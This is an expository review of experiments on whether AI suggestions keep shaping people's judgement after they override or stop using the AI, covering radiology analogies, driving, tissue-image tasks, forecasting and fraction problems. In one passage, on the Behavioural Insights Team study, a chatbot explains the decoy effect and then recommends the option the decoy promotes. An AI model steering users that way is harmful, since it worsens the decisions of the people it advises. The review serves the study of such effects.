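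Another problem with the original 58% is that it leaves out the 16% of trials in which participants never looked at both answers for long enough to trigger the prompt. Including these trials lowers the figure to 54%. In the simulation, excluding untriggered trials raises the target's share to 80% for balanced choices and 89% for lopsided ones. This happens because people look longest at the answer they prefer, so the trials that trigger the prompt are disproportionately those in which they already preferred the target. The higher share for lopsided choices could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the timing works best on people who have already made up their minds. Studying only the suggestions that people reject can mislead for a similar reason.

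A later experiment avoided the exclusions by showing and hiding the answers in a pattern copied from earlier participants' eye movements. Participants chose the target 53% of the time on moral questions, and the pattern had no effect on questions about helping others.

An AI tool could have a similar effect if it prompts a radiologist to confirm or reject a mark while she is looking at it. The experiments suggest that this might change a close decision but would rarely change a clear one. However, the effects are small, and the experiments used random targets that nobody had recommended.

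### What eyes and hands can reveal

Process tracing means recording someone's gaze or hand movements many times a second while they decide. It can show that they were drawn towards an option they didn't choose. Falandays and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved a cursor to "like" or "dislike" in response to various words. For "white people" the cursor went fairly straight to "like". For "black people" it also ended at "like", but curved towards "dislike" on the way.

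Similarly, when the radiologist overrides the AI, her cursor might swing towards "suspicious" before she clicks "harmless", revealing a hesitation that the click alone wouldn't show. But the curve wouldn't show that the AI caused her hesitation, because an ambiguous spot can make people hesitate even without an AI's suggestion. Researchers would have to compare her cursor paths with paths for the same kind of spot when the AI hadn't marked it.

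People sometimes reverse their choice after they have started to move. In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) had four people judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right and answer by moving a handle to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, yet participants occasionally veered towards the other target. The researchers propose that roughly the last 400 milliseconds of evidence came too late to affect the first choice, but that the brain kept processing some of it. Participants would then reverse their choice if the total evidence reached a new threshold on the other side. These reversals generally corrected more errors than they introduced.

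People reversed their choices less often when the targets were further apart, so that changing course took a larger movement. Three of the four participants showed this pattern. Burk and colleagues explain it in two different ways. In their abstract, they write that people required more evidence to reverse a choice and spent less time processing it, but in their results section, they write that people required less evidence and stopped processing sooner. Either combination could produce fewer reversals. Reversals were already rare in the easiest condition, at 1–5% of trials. A force that resisted movement between the targets had no detectable effect on how often people reversed.

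Falandays and colleagues tested a subtler kind of effort. They had 80 students answer 72 questions by moving a cursor to one of two boxes, and secretly slowed sideways movement away from a randomly chosen target to 45% of its normal speed. Participants chose the target 51.4% of the time, about one more choice per person than expected by chance. The effect was barely statistically significant, and nobody reported noticing the slower movement in one direction. Here the effect was no smaller on the questions that hadn't been balanced, perhaps because the slowing applied to every trial, whereas the timed prompt appeared only if people looked at both answers.

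These results are relevant to software in which accepting a suggestion takes one click and rejecting it takes several. Some people who intend to reject the suggestion might give up before they finish. But the experiments involved very small differences in effort, such as having to move a hand further, and a requirement to write a justification, for example, may affect people quite differently.

Eye tracking could show whether the radiologist examined the marked spot before rejecting the mark, and whether she searched the rest of the scan properly afterwards. It is harder to tell whether her gaze influenced her decision or only reflected it. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. Making them shift their gaze to one face more often moved their preference towards it by about 10%, but showing them one face for longer without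 a gaze shift did not.

No participant in these experiments was rejecting an AI's suggestion. A direct test could show radiologists comparable spots with and without a mark, and record their gaze, cursor and timing on every trial. Fitting a drift diffusion model to all the trials, rather than comparing only the overrides, would avoid treating the overrides as a random sample, because the model has to account for how often people agree with the AI as well as how quickly they override it.

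### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Signal detection theory takes a simpler approach, which ignores timing and looks at the kinds of mistakes people make. It separates sensitivity, or how well a person tells the cases apart, from the decision criterion, or how much evidence they require before answering "yes". Both depend on two rates. The hit rate H is the share of tumours that the radiologist calls suspicious, and the false alarm rate F is the share of harmless spots that she calls suspicious. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are

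d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower c means that she requires less evidence.

Suppose she reads 100 scans with tumours and 100 with harmless spots. Without AI, she flags 60 of the tumours and 23 of the harmless spots, so she gets 60 + 77 = 137 scans right. With AI, she flags 77 tumours and 40 harmless spots, so she gets 77 + 60 = 137 right. Her accuracy and sensitivity (about 1) stay the same, but her criterion drops from 0.25 to −0.25. She misses 17 fewer tumours and sends 17 more healthy people for tests, and a comparison of accuracy would show neither change.

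Benk and Miller (2026) report a shift of this kind in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They gave 290 people word puzzles that asked whether a particular theme was present among 16 words, some of them misleading. Everyone did ten training puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it. One group had no AI. Three groups received GPT-4 recommendations that the researchers had prepared in advance to be right 70% of the time. Of these three, one saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation, and one could also explore alternative interpretations. A fifth group received no recommendation but could explore the evidence with the AI's help.

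The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. All three groups that received recommendations had a lower criterion, or standard of evidence, than the group without AI. It was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with alternatives to explore. For people whose AI gave no recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which was not statistically significant. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower people's standard of evidence without changing their performance.

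Simply copying some of the AI's answers could produce similar numbers. Suppose that people without AI detect 25% of the real themes and wrongly accept 5% of the false ones, which gives a criterion of 1.16, the baseline in Benk and Miller's model. With AI, they copy its answer on one puzzle in ten and judge the rest as before. If the AI accepts 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones, their hit rate rises to 29.5% and their false alarm rate to 7.5%. The criterion falls by 0.17, sensitivity falls by 0.07, and accuracy rises from 60% to 61% if half the puzzles contain the theme. This is close to the result for the plain recommendation, even though these hypothetical participants never lowered their own standard of evidence.

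The experiment can't easily separate the two explanations, because it combines puzzles on which people followed the AI with puzzles on which they went against it. The distinction matters because copying has to stop when the recommendations do, whereas a lower standard could carry over into unaided decisions. Benk and Miller never took the AI away, so their results don't show whether the shift lasts.

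Whether this shift is a bias is also debatable. A criterion of 1.16 is very cautious. The best criterion would be 0 if half the puzzles contained the theme and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, and the recommendations moved people closer to 0. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection to study how readily people accept an AI's advice, whether or not it is right. Accepting more advice improved performance when the AI was more accurate than the person, and could hurt it when the person was more accurate. Similarly, how much evidence a radiologist should require presumably depends on how common tumours are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

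Two of Benk and Miller's other conclusions need caution. They recommend systems that help people explore evidence without telling them the answer, partly because the criterion of people who used one didn't differ significantly from that of people without AI. But it also differed by only 0.10 from that of people given plain recommendations. With standard errors of 0.06 and groups of similar size, that is too small to establish that the two designs have different effects. Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise doesn't protect people from AI's influence, since participants who knew more about the task were better at it but had a similar criterion. But the participants were lay people solving puzzles, so this is weak evidence about radiologists.

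### Switching control in a chess game

When an AI only makes suggestions, the person stays in charge of the task throughout. In other systems, control moves back and forth between the person and the AI. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) examines how people manage this. Eight players from a chess club each played a game with an AI partner against a computer opponent. At every turn, the player chose one of two roles. As the "brain", the player named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the AI decided how to move it. As the "hand", the player moved a piece of the type the AI had named.

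The researchers left out first moves and positions that were already won or lost. Of the remaining 381 choices, 133 were switches from one role to the other. Before a switch, players' eyes moved over more of the board and moved less predictably. Players also switched more often in fragile positions, where a single move can decide the game. In interviews, several said they let the AI choose the piece when they faced too many options, and took that choice back when they wanted to protect a valuable piece or avoid a blunder.

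Moves made just after a switch were slightly worse, losing an average of 43 hundredths of a pawn compared with 33 for other moves. The handover itself may not be the cause, because players tended to switch in difficult positions, where they might have played worse anyway, and the loss was similar whichever role they switched to. The 381 choices also came from only eight people, while the statistical tests appear to treat each choice as independent. The study's predictions of switches, based on players' behaviour and the state of the game, were right 64.7% of the time, but always predicting no switch would have been right about 65% of the time.

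Because the AI took part in every move, Nargund and colleagues measured when people want more or less control, but did not measure what influence the AI still has once they take control. A different analysis of such games could come closer to measuring that influence. If the AI has spent several turns preparing an attack on one side of the board, a player who takes over might continue the attack, even though she wouldn't have started it herself. To test this, researchers could give players the same position with different accounts of how it arose, or have some players reach it with the AI and others with a human partner.

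### Driving after the automation hands back the car

People adapt their movements to machines, and the adaptation can briefly continue after the machine stops helping or interfering. In experiments by Reza Shadmehr and colleagues, which Falandays and colleagues describe, people learned to move a handle accurately while a robot pushed it off course. When the robot suddenly stopped pushing, they overcorrected because they were still compensating for the force.

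Something similar can happen when a driver takes over from an automated car. Researchers measure how closely people follow the car in front by time headway, the time between the car in front passing a point on the road and the following car reaching it. In *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 28 drivers in a simulator. The drivers first followed a car manually. They then had automated drives with headways of 1.5 seconds and a very short 0.5 seconds, and took control again after each. One group had to watch the road during the automated drives, while the other did a task on a touch screen.

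Drivers followed more closely in every manual drive after automation than they had at the start. The change was larger after automated driving with a 0.5-second headway than with a 1.5-second one, and larger when a car was in front of them as they took over. Drivers who had been busy with the touch screen changed about as much as those who had watched the road, but the groups of 13 and 15 people may have been too small to reveal a difference. The drivers' comments suggested they were unaware of following more closely, and they said they preferred longer headways during automated driving.

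The baseline drive always came first and everyone used automation, so time at the wheel might explain part of the overall change. It can't as easily explain why the shorter headway had a larger effect, because the researchers varied the order of the two headways. Comparing how people drove after the automated car followed closely with how they drove after it kept further back is therefore a better test of residual influence than comparing either with the baseline.

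One precedent for this study, an experiment on automated convoys, compared drivers who used automation with drivers who never did. Nineteen people drove 12 km manually, then 33 km in an automated convoy at 100 km/h with a headway of 0.3 seconds (about 8 metres), and then another 12 km manually. Their average headway fell from 2.7 seconds before the convoy to 2.1 seconds after it (from about 75 to 58 metres). Twenty-two others who drove manually throughout left slightly larger gaps as time went on. This comparison makes fatigue or boredom a poor explanation for the fall, although the drivers were not randomly assigned to the groups, and the manual group was tested later and at another university.

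Drivers also wandered more within their lane after the convoy than before it. This increase did not differ significantly from the change in the comparison group, who had driven manually all along, so it does not show that automation caused the wandering.

The shorter headways lengthened steadily after the handover, and about 10 km later, or roughly six minutes at that speed, they were back to where they had been at the end of the first manual drive. The drivers may have followed closely at first because they had grown used to seeing a car close in front, and so underestimated how near it was. Or, after twenty uneventful minutes, they may have come to think that driving close was safe. The steady recovery fits both explanations, since either effect could fade as people drove normally again.

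Results from ordinary cars with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a set gap, are less consistent. According to Louw and colleagues, one earlier study found that people kept shorter gaps after using it, another found that experienced users kept longer gaps, and a third found no change. The very short gaps in the simulator experiments may therefore partly explain the effect.

This evidence is much more relevant to the handover than to what happens when someone rejects a suggestion. The drivers sat in a car that stayed half a second behind the one ahead for many minutes, and then set their own distance by eye. They never had to consider that gap as a proposal and turn it down. A radiologist using an AI sees marks on some scans, thinks about them one at a time, and can often say why she disagrees. Getting used to a short following distance may have little in common with forming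 an opinion about a spot on a scan.

The comparison between two ways of automating the same task is the most useful thing to carry over. One group of radiologists could work for a morning with an AI that marks every faint spot, and another with an AI that marks only the obvious ones. Both groups would then read the same scans without AI. If the first group flagged more spots at the beginning, and the difference shrank from scan to scan, that would resemble what happened to the drivers. The time it took could be very different, because a driver sees the gap in front of her all the time and can correct it at once, whereas a radiologist who has called a spot harmless may wait months to find out whether she was right. We therefore can't use the drivers' recovery within 10 km to estimate how many scans a radiologist would need.

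## Do people repeat an AI's errors once it is switched off?

Several experiments have found bias inheritance in judgements about images, which are closer to a radiologist's work than driving is. But the main ones tested people straight after the AI's last suggestion, so they provide little evidence about whether the bias lasts into the following week.

### An AI with one consistent mistake

In Vicente and Matute's tissue-sorting task, half of the participants learned that an image with more dark cells than light ones was positive for the invented disease. The other half learned the reverse, so a general preference for one colour can't explain the results. Everyone practised on 12 images first, and the researchers excluded people who failed to get five of the last six right on a second attempt.

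The simulated AI was wrong only on images with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, which it always classified as positive. In the first experiment, none of these images appeared among the first ten, so participants saw the AI get ten images right before it made a mistake.

That experiment had no unaided phase, so it can't show whether the labels' influence lasted.

### How much of the effect remained

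The second experiment did have an unaided phase. These were the error rates on the 40/60 images for the 100 people who started with the AI and the 99 who never used it:

| | First phase | Second phase (no AI for anyone) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI in the first phase | 35% | 18% |
| Never used the AI | 6% | 5% |
| Difference | 29 points | 13 points |

Dividing the second difference by the first gives the share of the AI's effect that remained:

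(0.18 − 0.05) / (0.35 − 0.06) = 0.13 / 0.29 ≈ 45%

A little over half of the effect disappeared when the labels were removed, as we'd expect if people had been copying some of them. Copying can't explain the rest, because people no longer had any labels to copy.

The 45% is a rough figure. Given how much individuals varied, the 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Even if we treat the 29 points as exact, the share retained could plausibly be anything from a fifth to two-thirds. The 35% is also an average over a phase in which errors were rising, as participants got significantly more of the last five 40/60 images wrong than of the first five. The share retained would be lower than 45% if we compared it with the AI's effect at the end of the phase.

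The 45% of the bias that remained was not spread evenly across people. If all 100 people had had the same 18% chance of getting each of the five images wrong, the standard deviation of their individual error rates would have been about 17 percentage points, but it was 31. Some people must have repeated the AI's mistake far more often than others, and many may not have repeated it at all.

### When the errors barely fell

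Everyone in the third experiment used the AI for half of the task. The group that started with the AI got 37% of the 40/60 images wrong while using it and 33% wrong after it was switched off. The group that started alone got 7% wrong at first and 37% wrong once the AI was switched on. Practising alone first gave no visible protection, since both groups had the same error rate with the AI.

The calculation from the second experiment gives a strange result here:

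(0.33 − 0.37) / (0.37 − 0.07) = −0.04 / 0.30 ≈ −13%

This result doesn't show that the AI's influence reversed once it was off, because the other group was using the AI in the second phase, so its 37% error rate doesn't measure how people do without one. The fall from 37% to 33% alone doesn't show whether the influence persisted either, because it doesn't account for how low the error rate would have been if these people had never used the AI.

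The best available substitute is how the other group did in the first phase, before it had seen any of the AI's labels:

(0.33 − 0.07) / (0.37 − 0.07) = 0.26 / 0.30 ≈ 87%

This compares people who had already sorted 40 images with people who were just starting. Practice probably distorts the comparison only slightly, because in the second experiment the people who never used the AI barely improved (their error rate fell from 6% to 5%).

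It isn't clear why so much more of the effect remained than in the second experiment. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the images instead of a sixth, which might have made its mistake look more like a rule. But the instructions clearly marked when the AI was on and when it was off, which should have made it easier to start afresh. Vicente and Matute report that errors did not fall significantly when the AI went off, but the p-value was 0.085, so there may well have been a real drop that the experiment was too small to confirm.

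They conclude that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term". Their data don't support this, because the unaided phase took place in the same session as the AI-assisted phase.

### Images with no right answer

The unaided phases also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The instructions didn't cover these, and the AI had never labelled one. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI sorted an average of 2.91 of the five (58%) in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 (43%) for people who had never used it.

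The difference was statistically significant, but nearly half of it came from the comparison group, which happened to lean the other way. People who had used the AI were only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The third experiment gives clearer evidence. The group that had already used the AI sorted 74% of the ambiguous images in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 53% for the group that hadn't seen it yet.

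Vicente and Matute describe this as people generalising the AI's bias to new cases. That seems right, but generalising in this way isn't obviously a mistake. The rule doesn't classify a 50/50 image, so someone who remembers that the AI called slightly lighter images positive has at least a weak reason to call this one positive too. On a 40/60 image, however, the person's answer is wrong under the rule.

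### A slow return or a learned rule

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have stopped looking carefully while the AI was on and needed time to start again, or they may have learned from the AI's labels a new standard for what counts as positive.

Carelessness should spread mistakes across images of similar difficulty, and an image with 60% dark cells is exactly as hard as one with 40%. In the unaided phases, however, most of the mistakes were on the images that the AI had got wrong:

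| Dark / light cells | AI's label | Experiment 2, after the AI | Experiment 2, never used it | Experiment 3, after the AI | Experiment 3, before the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | Positive (right) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60/40 | Positive (right) | 2% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| 40/60 | Positive (wrong) | 18% | 5% | 33% | 7% |
| 30/70 | Negative (right) | 2% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The last row is interesting because the AI had labelled those images correctly. The AI's answers fit a rule of calling an image positive if more than about 35% of its cells are dark. Someone judging by eye with a 35% cutoff will occasionally call a 30/70 image positive, but with a 50% cutoff they almost never will. Vicente and Matute don't test these small differences, but 5% against 0% would be unlikely to arise by chance. People may have learned roughly where the AI's cutoff was, rather than memorising which images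 it called positive.

The third experiment also allowed some time for a gradual recovery to appear. If people had been regaining their concentration, they should have made fewer mistakes on the last five 40/60 images than on the first five. The researchers found no significant difference, though comparing two sets of five images can only reveal a fairly large change.

Carelessness may still have contributed. Someone who only glances at a 40/60 image may think it looks about even, and then choose the answer the AI used to give. If so, people made the mistake only when they had both learned a preference for that answer and failed to look carefully.

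A simpler version of the learned standard is that people may just have come to expect more positives, because the AI called 40 of the 60 images in the second experiment positive when only 30 were. This would push them towards "positive" whenever they were unsure, even if they had learned nothing about 40/60 images in particular.

Researchers could add a group whose AI is always right to test whether people repeat the errors because they are slow to start looking carefully again or because they learned a rule from the AI. This group would have as much reason to stop looking carefully, but no error to learn. If they also got many 40/60 images wrong after the AI was switched off, the problem would be attention. If they did as well as people who had never used an AI, the problem would be the biased labels. Researchers could then test whether people had only learned to expect more positives by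 adding enough clearly negative images to make half of the biased AI's labels negative.

### Medical students who were slightly more accurate elsewhere

*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with 86 medical students. One group sorted tissue images with an AI that was again consistently wrong on the 40/60 images, while the others sorted them alone. Everyone then worked without help.

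According to figures that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite, the students who had used the AI got 26% of the 40/60 images wrong in the unaided phase, compared with 1% for the others. On the ambiguous 50/50 images, they chose the answer that matched the AI's bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. Medical students were therefore susceptible too, though their training would have helped little with an invented disease whose only sign is the colour of the cells.

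On the remaining images, however, the students who had used the AI made almost no mistakes, while those who had never used it got about 2% wrong. This advantage may come from the same bias rather than from any skill the AI taught them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that one change could produce both results. A student who needs fewer dark cells to call an image positive will wrongly accept more 40/60 images, but will also miss fewer real positives that have only slightly more dark cells than light.

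Whether such a student is better or worse overall depends on which images come up. Losing 25 points on the 40/60 images and gaining 2 on the rest breaks even when the share of 40/60 images, p, satisfies

0.25p = 0.02(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 7%. If fewer than about one image in 14 were of this kind, the students who had used the biased AI would get more right in total. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the AI had trained them well, even though they failed a quarter of the patients with one kind of tissue.

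The 2-point gain is weak evidence because both groups were close to perfect on those images. The published tests also treat a student's answers as independent of each other, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The 25-point difference is much larger and consistent with the earlier experiments.

### Feedback, and a test with only one right answer

How an AI helps people might affect what they learn from it. Federico Cabitza and Lucía Vicente studied this with 289 medical students, 221 of whom had an AI's support in a simulated diagnosis task. One group received only the AI's advice. Another also saw the AI's confidence level, and a third learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right.

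The students then diagnosed 70 cases alone. Thirty of these depended on a criterion that the researchers had kept hidden. Students who had received feedback got 55.8% of them right, compared with 48.0% for those who had received only advice and 46.2% for those who had also seen the AI's confidence. In their reanalysis, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found both differences statistically significant. Cabitza and Vicente interpret the pattern to mean that the students learned to diagnose, and that those who had feedback learned more.

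The right answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so students could have scored higher by recognising the hidden criterion or just by saying "positive" more readily.

The other 40 cases depended on criteria the students knew. The feedback group got 74.2% of them right, while the advice-only group got 78.3%. Students in the feedback group therefore averaged about 2.3 more correct answers on the hidden-criterion cases and about 1.6 fewer on the others, so the groups' totals were nearly the same. A lower standard of evidence could explain this pattern, although the students might also have learned the hidden criterion and applied it where it didn't belong. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues conclude only that the way an AI gave its support influenced what students did later. Even that conclusion depends on the groups being comparable, which is less certain because the researchers assigned students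 by month of birth instead of at random.

These comparisons are all between different kinds of AI support, so they don't show what the students would have done if they had never used an AI.

### Answering before the AI does

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ruled out copying in a different way, by having participants give their own answer on every trial before they saw the AI's.

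People saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad and half were more happy. An initial group of 50 people had a slight bias, calling 53% of the sets sad. When the researchers trained an AI on those answers, it exaggerated the bias and called 65% of new sets sad. It did this because the answers were noisy. An AI that can't predict individual answers well can improve its score by giving the more common answer more often.

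A second group of 50 people called 49.9% of the sets sad before working with this AI. In each of the next 300 trials, they answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed, they kept their answer about two-thirds of the time. But their initial answers drifted towards the AI's bias. They called 50.7% of the sets sad in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last, with an average of 56.3% across all blocks.

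People overrode the AI most of the time when it disagreed with them, but they still came to judge new faces more as it did. A comparison group that saw other people's answers hardly changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%. The AI group shifted 5.5 percentage points more, so practice or tiredness is unlikely to explain the change.

Part of the difference arose because the AI's answers were more biased than people's, and part because participants knew the answers came from an AI. In the last block, participants called 61.4% of the sets sad when they knew the AI was an AI. The figure was 55.3% when the researchers presented the same AI as a human, and 54.6% when they presented human answers as an AI's.

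The researchers found the same thing with estimates on a continuous scale. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, then worked with three algorithms in varying order. One was accurate, one was noisy and one overestimated by about 25 points. Participants had to decide how much weight to give each algorithm's estimate before seeing it, so they could judge the algorithm only by its record. With the biased algorithm, their own estimates were about 2 points higher than at the start, a shift equal to 8% of the algorithm's bias. In a follow-up with five blocks of the biased algorithm alone, the bias in people's estimates averaged 5 points and grew over time.

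An accurate algorithm made people more accurate too. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points in the main experiment, and by 3.6 points in a longer follow-up. People seem to have treated each of the algorithm's answers as feedback on their own and learned from it, even when it was wrong. Glickman and Sharot note that this can be rational if someone believes the AI is better at the task. Participants in the faces experiment had no other feedback, so they had little way to discover that it wasn't better.

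The influence may also fade quickly, though the evidence is weak. The order of the algorithms varied, so some people used the accurate or the noisy one after the biased one. On average, however, people's estimates with those two were not significantly more biased than at the start. New answers may have replaced what people had learned from the biased algorithm, but the researchers don't report this comparison separately for people who had just used the biased algorithm.

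In the faces and dots experiments, people gave each answer a few seconds after seeing the AI's previous one and a few seconds before seeing its next, so they may have shifted partly because they expected to see the AI's view shortly. A third experiment comes closer to a real unaided phase. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for portraits of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. They then had 100 people repeatedly choose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants did this before and after looking at either the generated portraits or abstract patterns. Those who had seen the portraits chose White men significantly more often afterwards, while those who had seen the patterns did not.

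Kwong and colleagues' clinical case study covers years instead of minutes. It describes the SickKids nurse practitioner who came to send fewer children for nuclear scans. Her case resembles the faces experiment more than the tissue experiments because she was still working with the model as her judgement changed, so we can't tell from it how much of the change would have lasted without the model. The study also had no planted error whose repetition the researchers could count.

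### Where researchers did not find it

The effect could be weaker with real medical images than with squares of coloured cells. Keith Dreyer, chief science officer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, told Scientific American that the premise of Vicente and Matute's study "is not consistent with medical imaging". Radiologists have read thousands of scans before they use the AI, and they eventually learn of some of their mistakes from biopsies and later scans. Participants in the tissue experiments had practised on 12 images. But the effect could also be stronger in radiology, because radiologists have no rule as simple as counting dark cells and may find it harder to recognise when an AI's label is wrong.

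The only large study of experienced forecasters found no sign that they had inherited AI errors, but it was a weak test. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors were strongly correlated (0.77 on average), so people who consulted different models would have seen much the same mistakes.

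Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after the start of February 2023. The crowd moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but both were getting closer to what actually happened. Once Spiro controlled for the outcome, the crowd moved only 0.23 points towards the models for every 10 points between them (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.73).

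Spiro warns that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of this size. The confidence interval is still informative, since even its upper end would mean that the crowd moved less than a tenth of the way. The timing is a bigger problem. The three models he tested, including GPT-4o, came out in 2024 or later, so nobody could have consulted them in February 2023. People could have used the original ChatGPT, but few had used it for more than two months. The data also don't show which forecasters used AI, and the site's forecasts are medians, which a minority of users can hardly move.

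Spiro also compared how far people and the models overestimated the chances of events in five areas, such as technology and health. The two patterns were very similar before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87), but not afterwards. With only five areas, the change could easily be chance. The models learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up errors that people already made. Finding that AI users share an AI's biases is therefore not enough to show that they inherited them. Experiments with an invented disease avoid this problem, because nobody had an opinion about it beforehand.

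The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to policy, tested whether the effects of a real chatbot's advice carried over to decisions made without it. Its paper *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) gave 3,793 adults in the UK and the US scenarios designed to provoke common reasoning errors. In one, they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard about a better room that was free. People should ignore money they can't get back. But without AI, participants were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel booking if they had already paid $300 than if they had paid $30. Among those who had to consult the chatbot, the difference was 16 points.

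The chatbot made another error worse. Participants chose between a cheap magazine subscription and an expensive one, and half of them also saw a decoy that cost as much as the expensive subscription but offered less. Adding the decoy reduced the share who chose the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points without AI and by about 30 with the chatbot. BIT reports that the chatbot could correctly explain how the decoy worked and then recommend the expensive subscription, which the decoy was meant to promote.

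BIT then removed the chatbot and gave everyone two new problems of the same kinds, about gym membership and a cinema ticket. People who had used the chatbot and people who hadn't no longer differed significantly in the size of either error. Neither the earlier improvement on the first kind of problem nor the earlier harm on the second detectably carried over.

This doesn't establish that nothing carried over. Each test was a single question, and BIT doesn't state how close the groups' results had to be to count as equal. The groups also dropped out at different rates, which could have hidden or created a difference in their results. Of the people without AI, 94% finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the chatbot and 65% of those whose chatbot asked them questions to make them reflect.

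Still, the contrast with the tissue experiments is plausible. Vicente and Matute's participants saw the same wrong label ten times and then sorted more images of the same kind. BIT's participants had one conversation about a meeting room, and would have had to notice that a cinema ticket raised the same issue. Teachers know pupils who can solve a problem in the form they practised but don't recognise it in another. If an AI's influence works similarly, people may repeat its mistakes mostly in work that resembles what they did with it, such as reading scans all day, and much less after occasional advice on unrelated questions.

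## Do effort and skill recover when the help is withdrawn?

People who take over from an AI must be both able and willing to do the work. In several experiments, people who had a few minutes of AI help then solved fewer problems alone than people who had none, and tended to give up on more of them. The main studies ended too soon to show whether people's effort and skill recovered.

Someone who has picked up none of an AI's errors may still struggle to do its work themselves. The radiologist can switch off her AI whenever she likes, but this achieves little if she then skims the scans. She might also leave on a system she distrusts because reading scans without it has come to feel like too much work.

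### Fractions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues report three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar. The chatbot already had the solutions, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups three more problems. Everyone could skip problems, and pay didn't depend on correct answers.

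People who had lost access to the AI solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 74% for the control group (73% according to the project's web page). They skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% for the control group.

The control group lost more people than the AI group, which may have inflated this gap. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with an AI could solve three without understanding fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Removing the same share of the AI group would have excluded about 44 more people. If all 44 had got every test problem wrong, the rest of the AI group would have solved about 75%, leaving no gap. That is the extreme case, but people who can't solve three easy problems without help probably did badly on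 the test too.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this problem. Everyone first took a short test without AI, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups had something taken away. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. This gap was much smaller than in the first experiment but still statistically significant, while the difference in how often people skipped problems was not significant. Among people who had got everything right on the first test, the gap in problems solved was 7 percentage points.

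In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. They answered five questions with or without AI, then three alone. The gap here was 13 points.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | Lost the AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Never had it | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2. Fractions, tighter controls | Lost the AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
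| | Never had it | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3. Reading | Lost the AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Never had it | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two. In each experiment, extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap and extra mistakes for the other half. Not all of the skipping can be attributed to low motivation, since people also skip problems they can't do.

The instructions may explain some of the difference. In the second experiment, the researchers strongly encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time. People who already had their working in front of them may have found it easier to keep going. The low stakes matter too. If the pay is the same either way, it is sensible to skip a tedious fraction problem, but a doctor with a patient waiting has much more reason to persist.

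### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot. Most (61%) had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, which is close to the control group's results.

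These results don't show that hints are harmless and answers are harmful, because the researchers randomly assigned only whether people had the AI, and people then chose how to use it. Those who wanted to understand fractions may have been more likely to ask for hints, and would perhaps have done better in any case. The three groups had similar scores on the first test, but it had only three easy problems and may well have missed differences in ability or interest.

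The people who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the test problems, 12 points more than the control group, although neither group had used an AI. An unused chatbot is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so the difference probably arose because people who turn down such help tend to be more able or more determined. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't establish causes.

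### Two chatbots in mathematics classes

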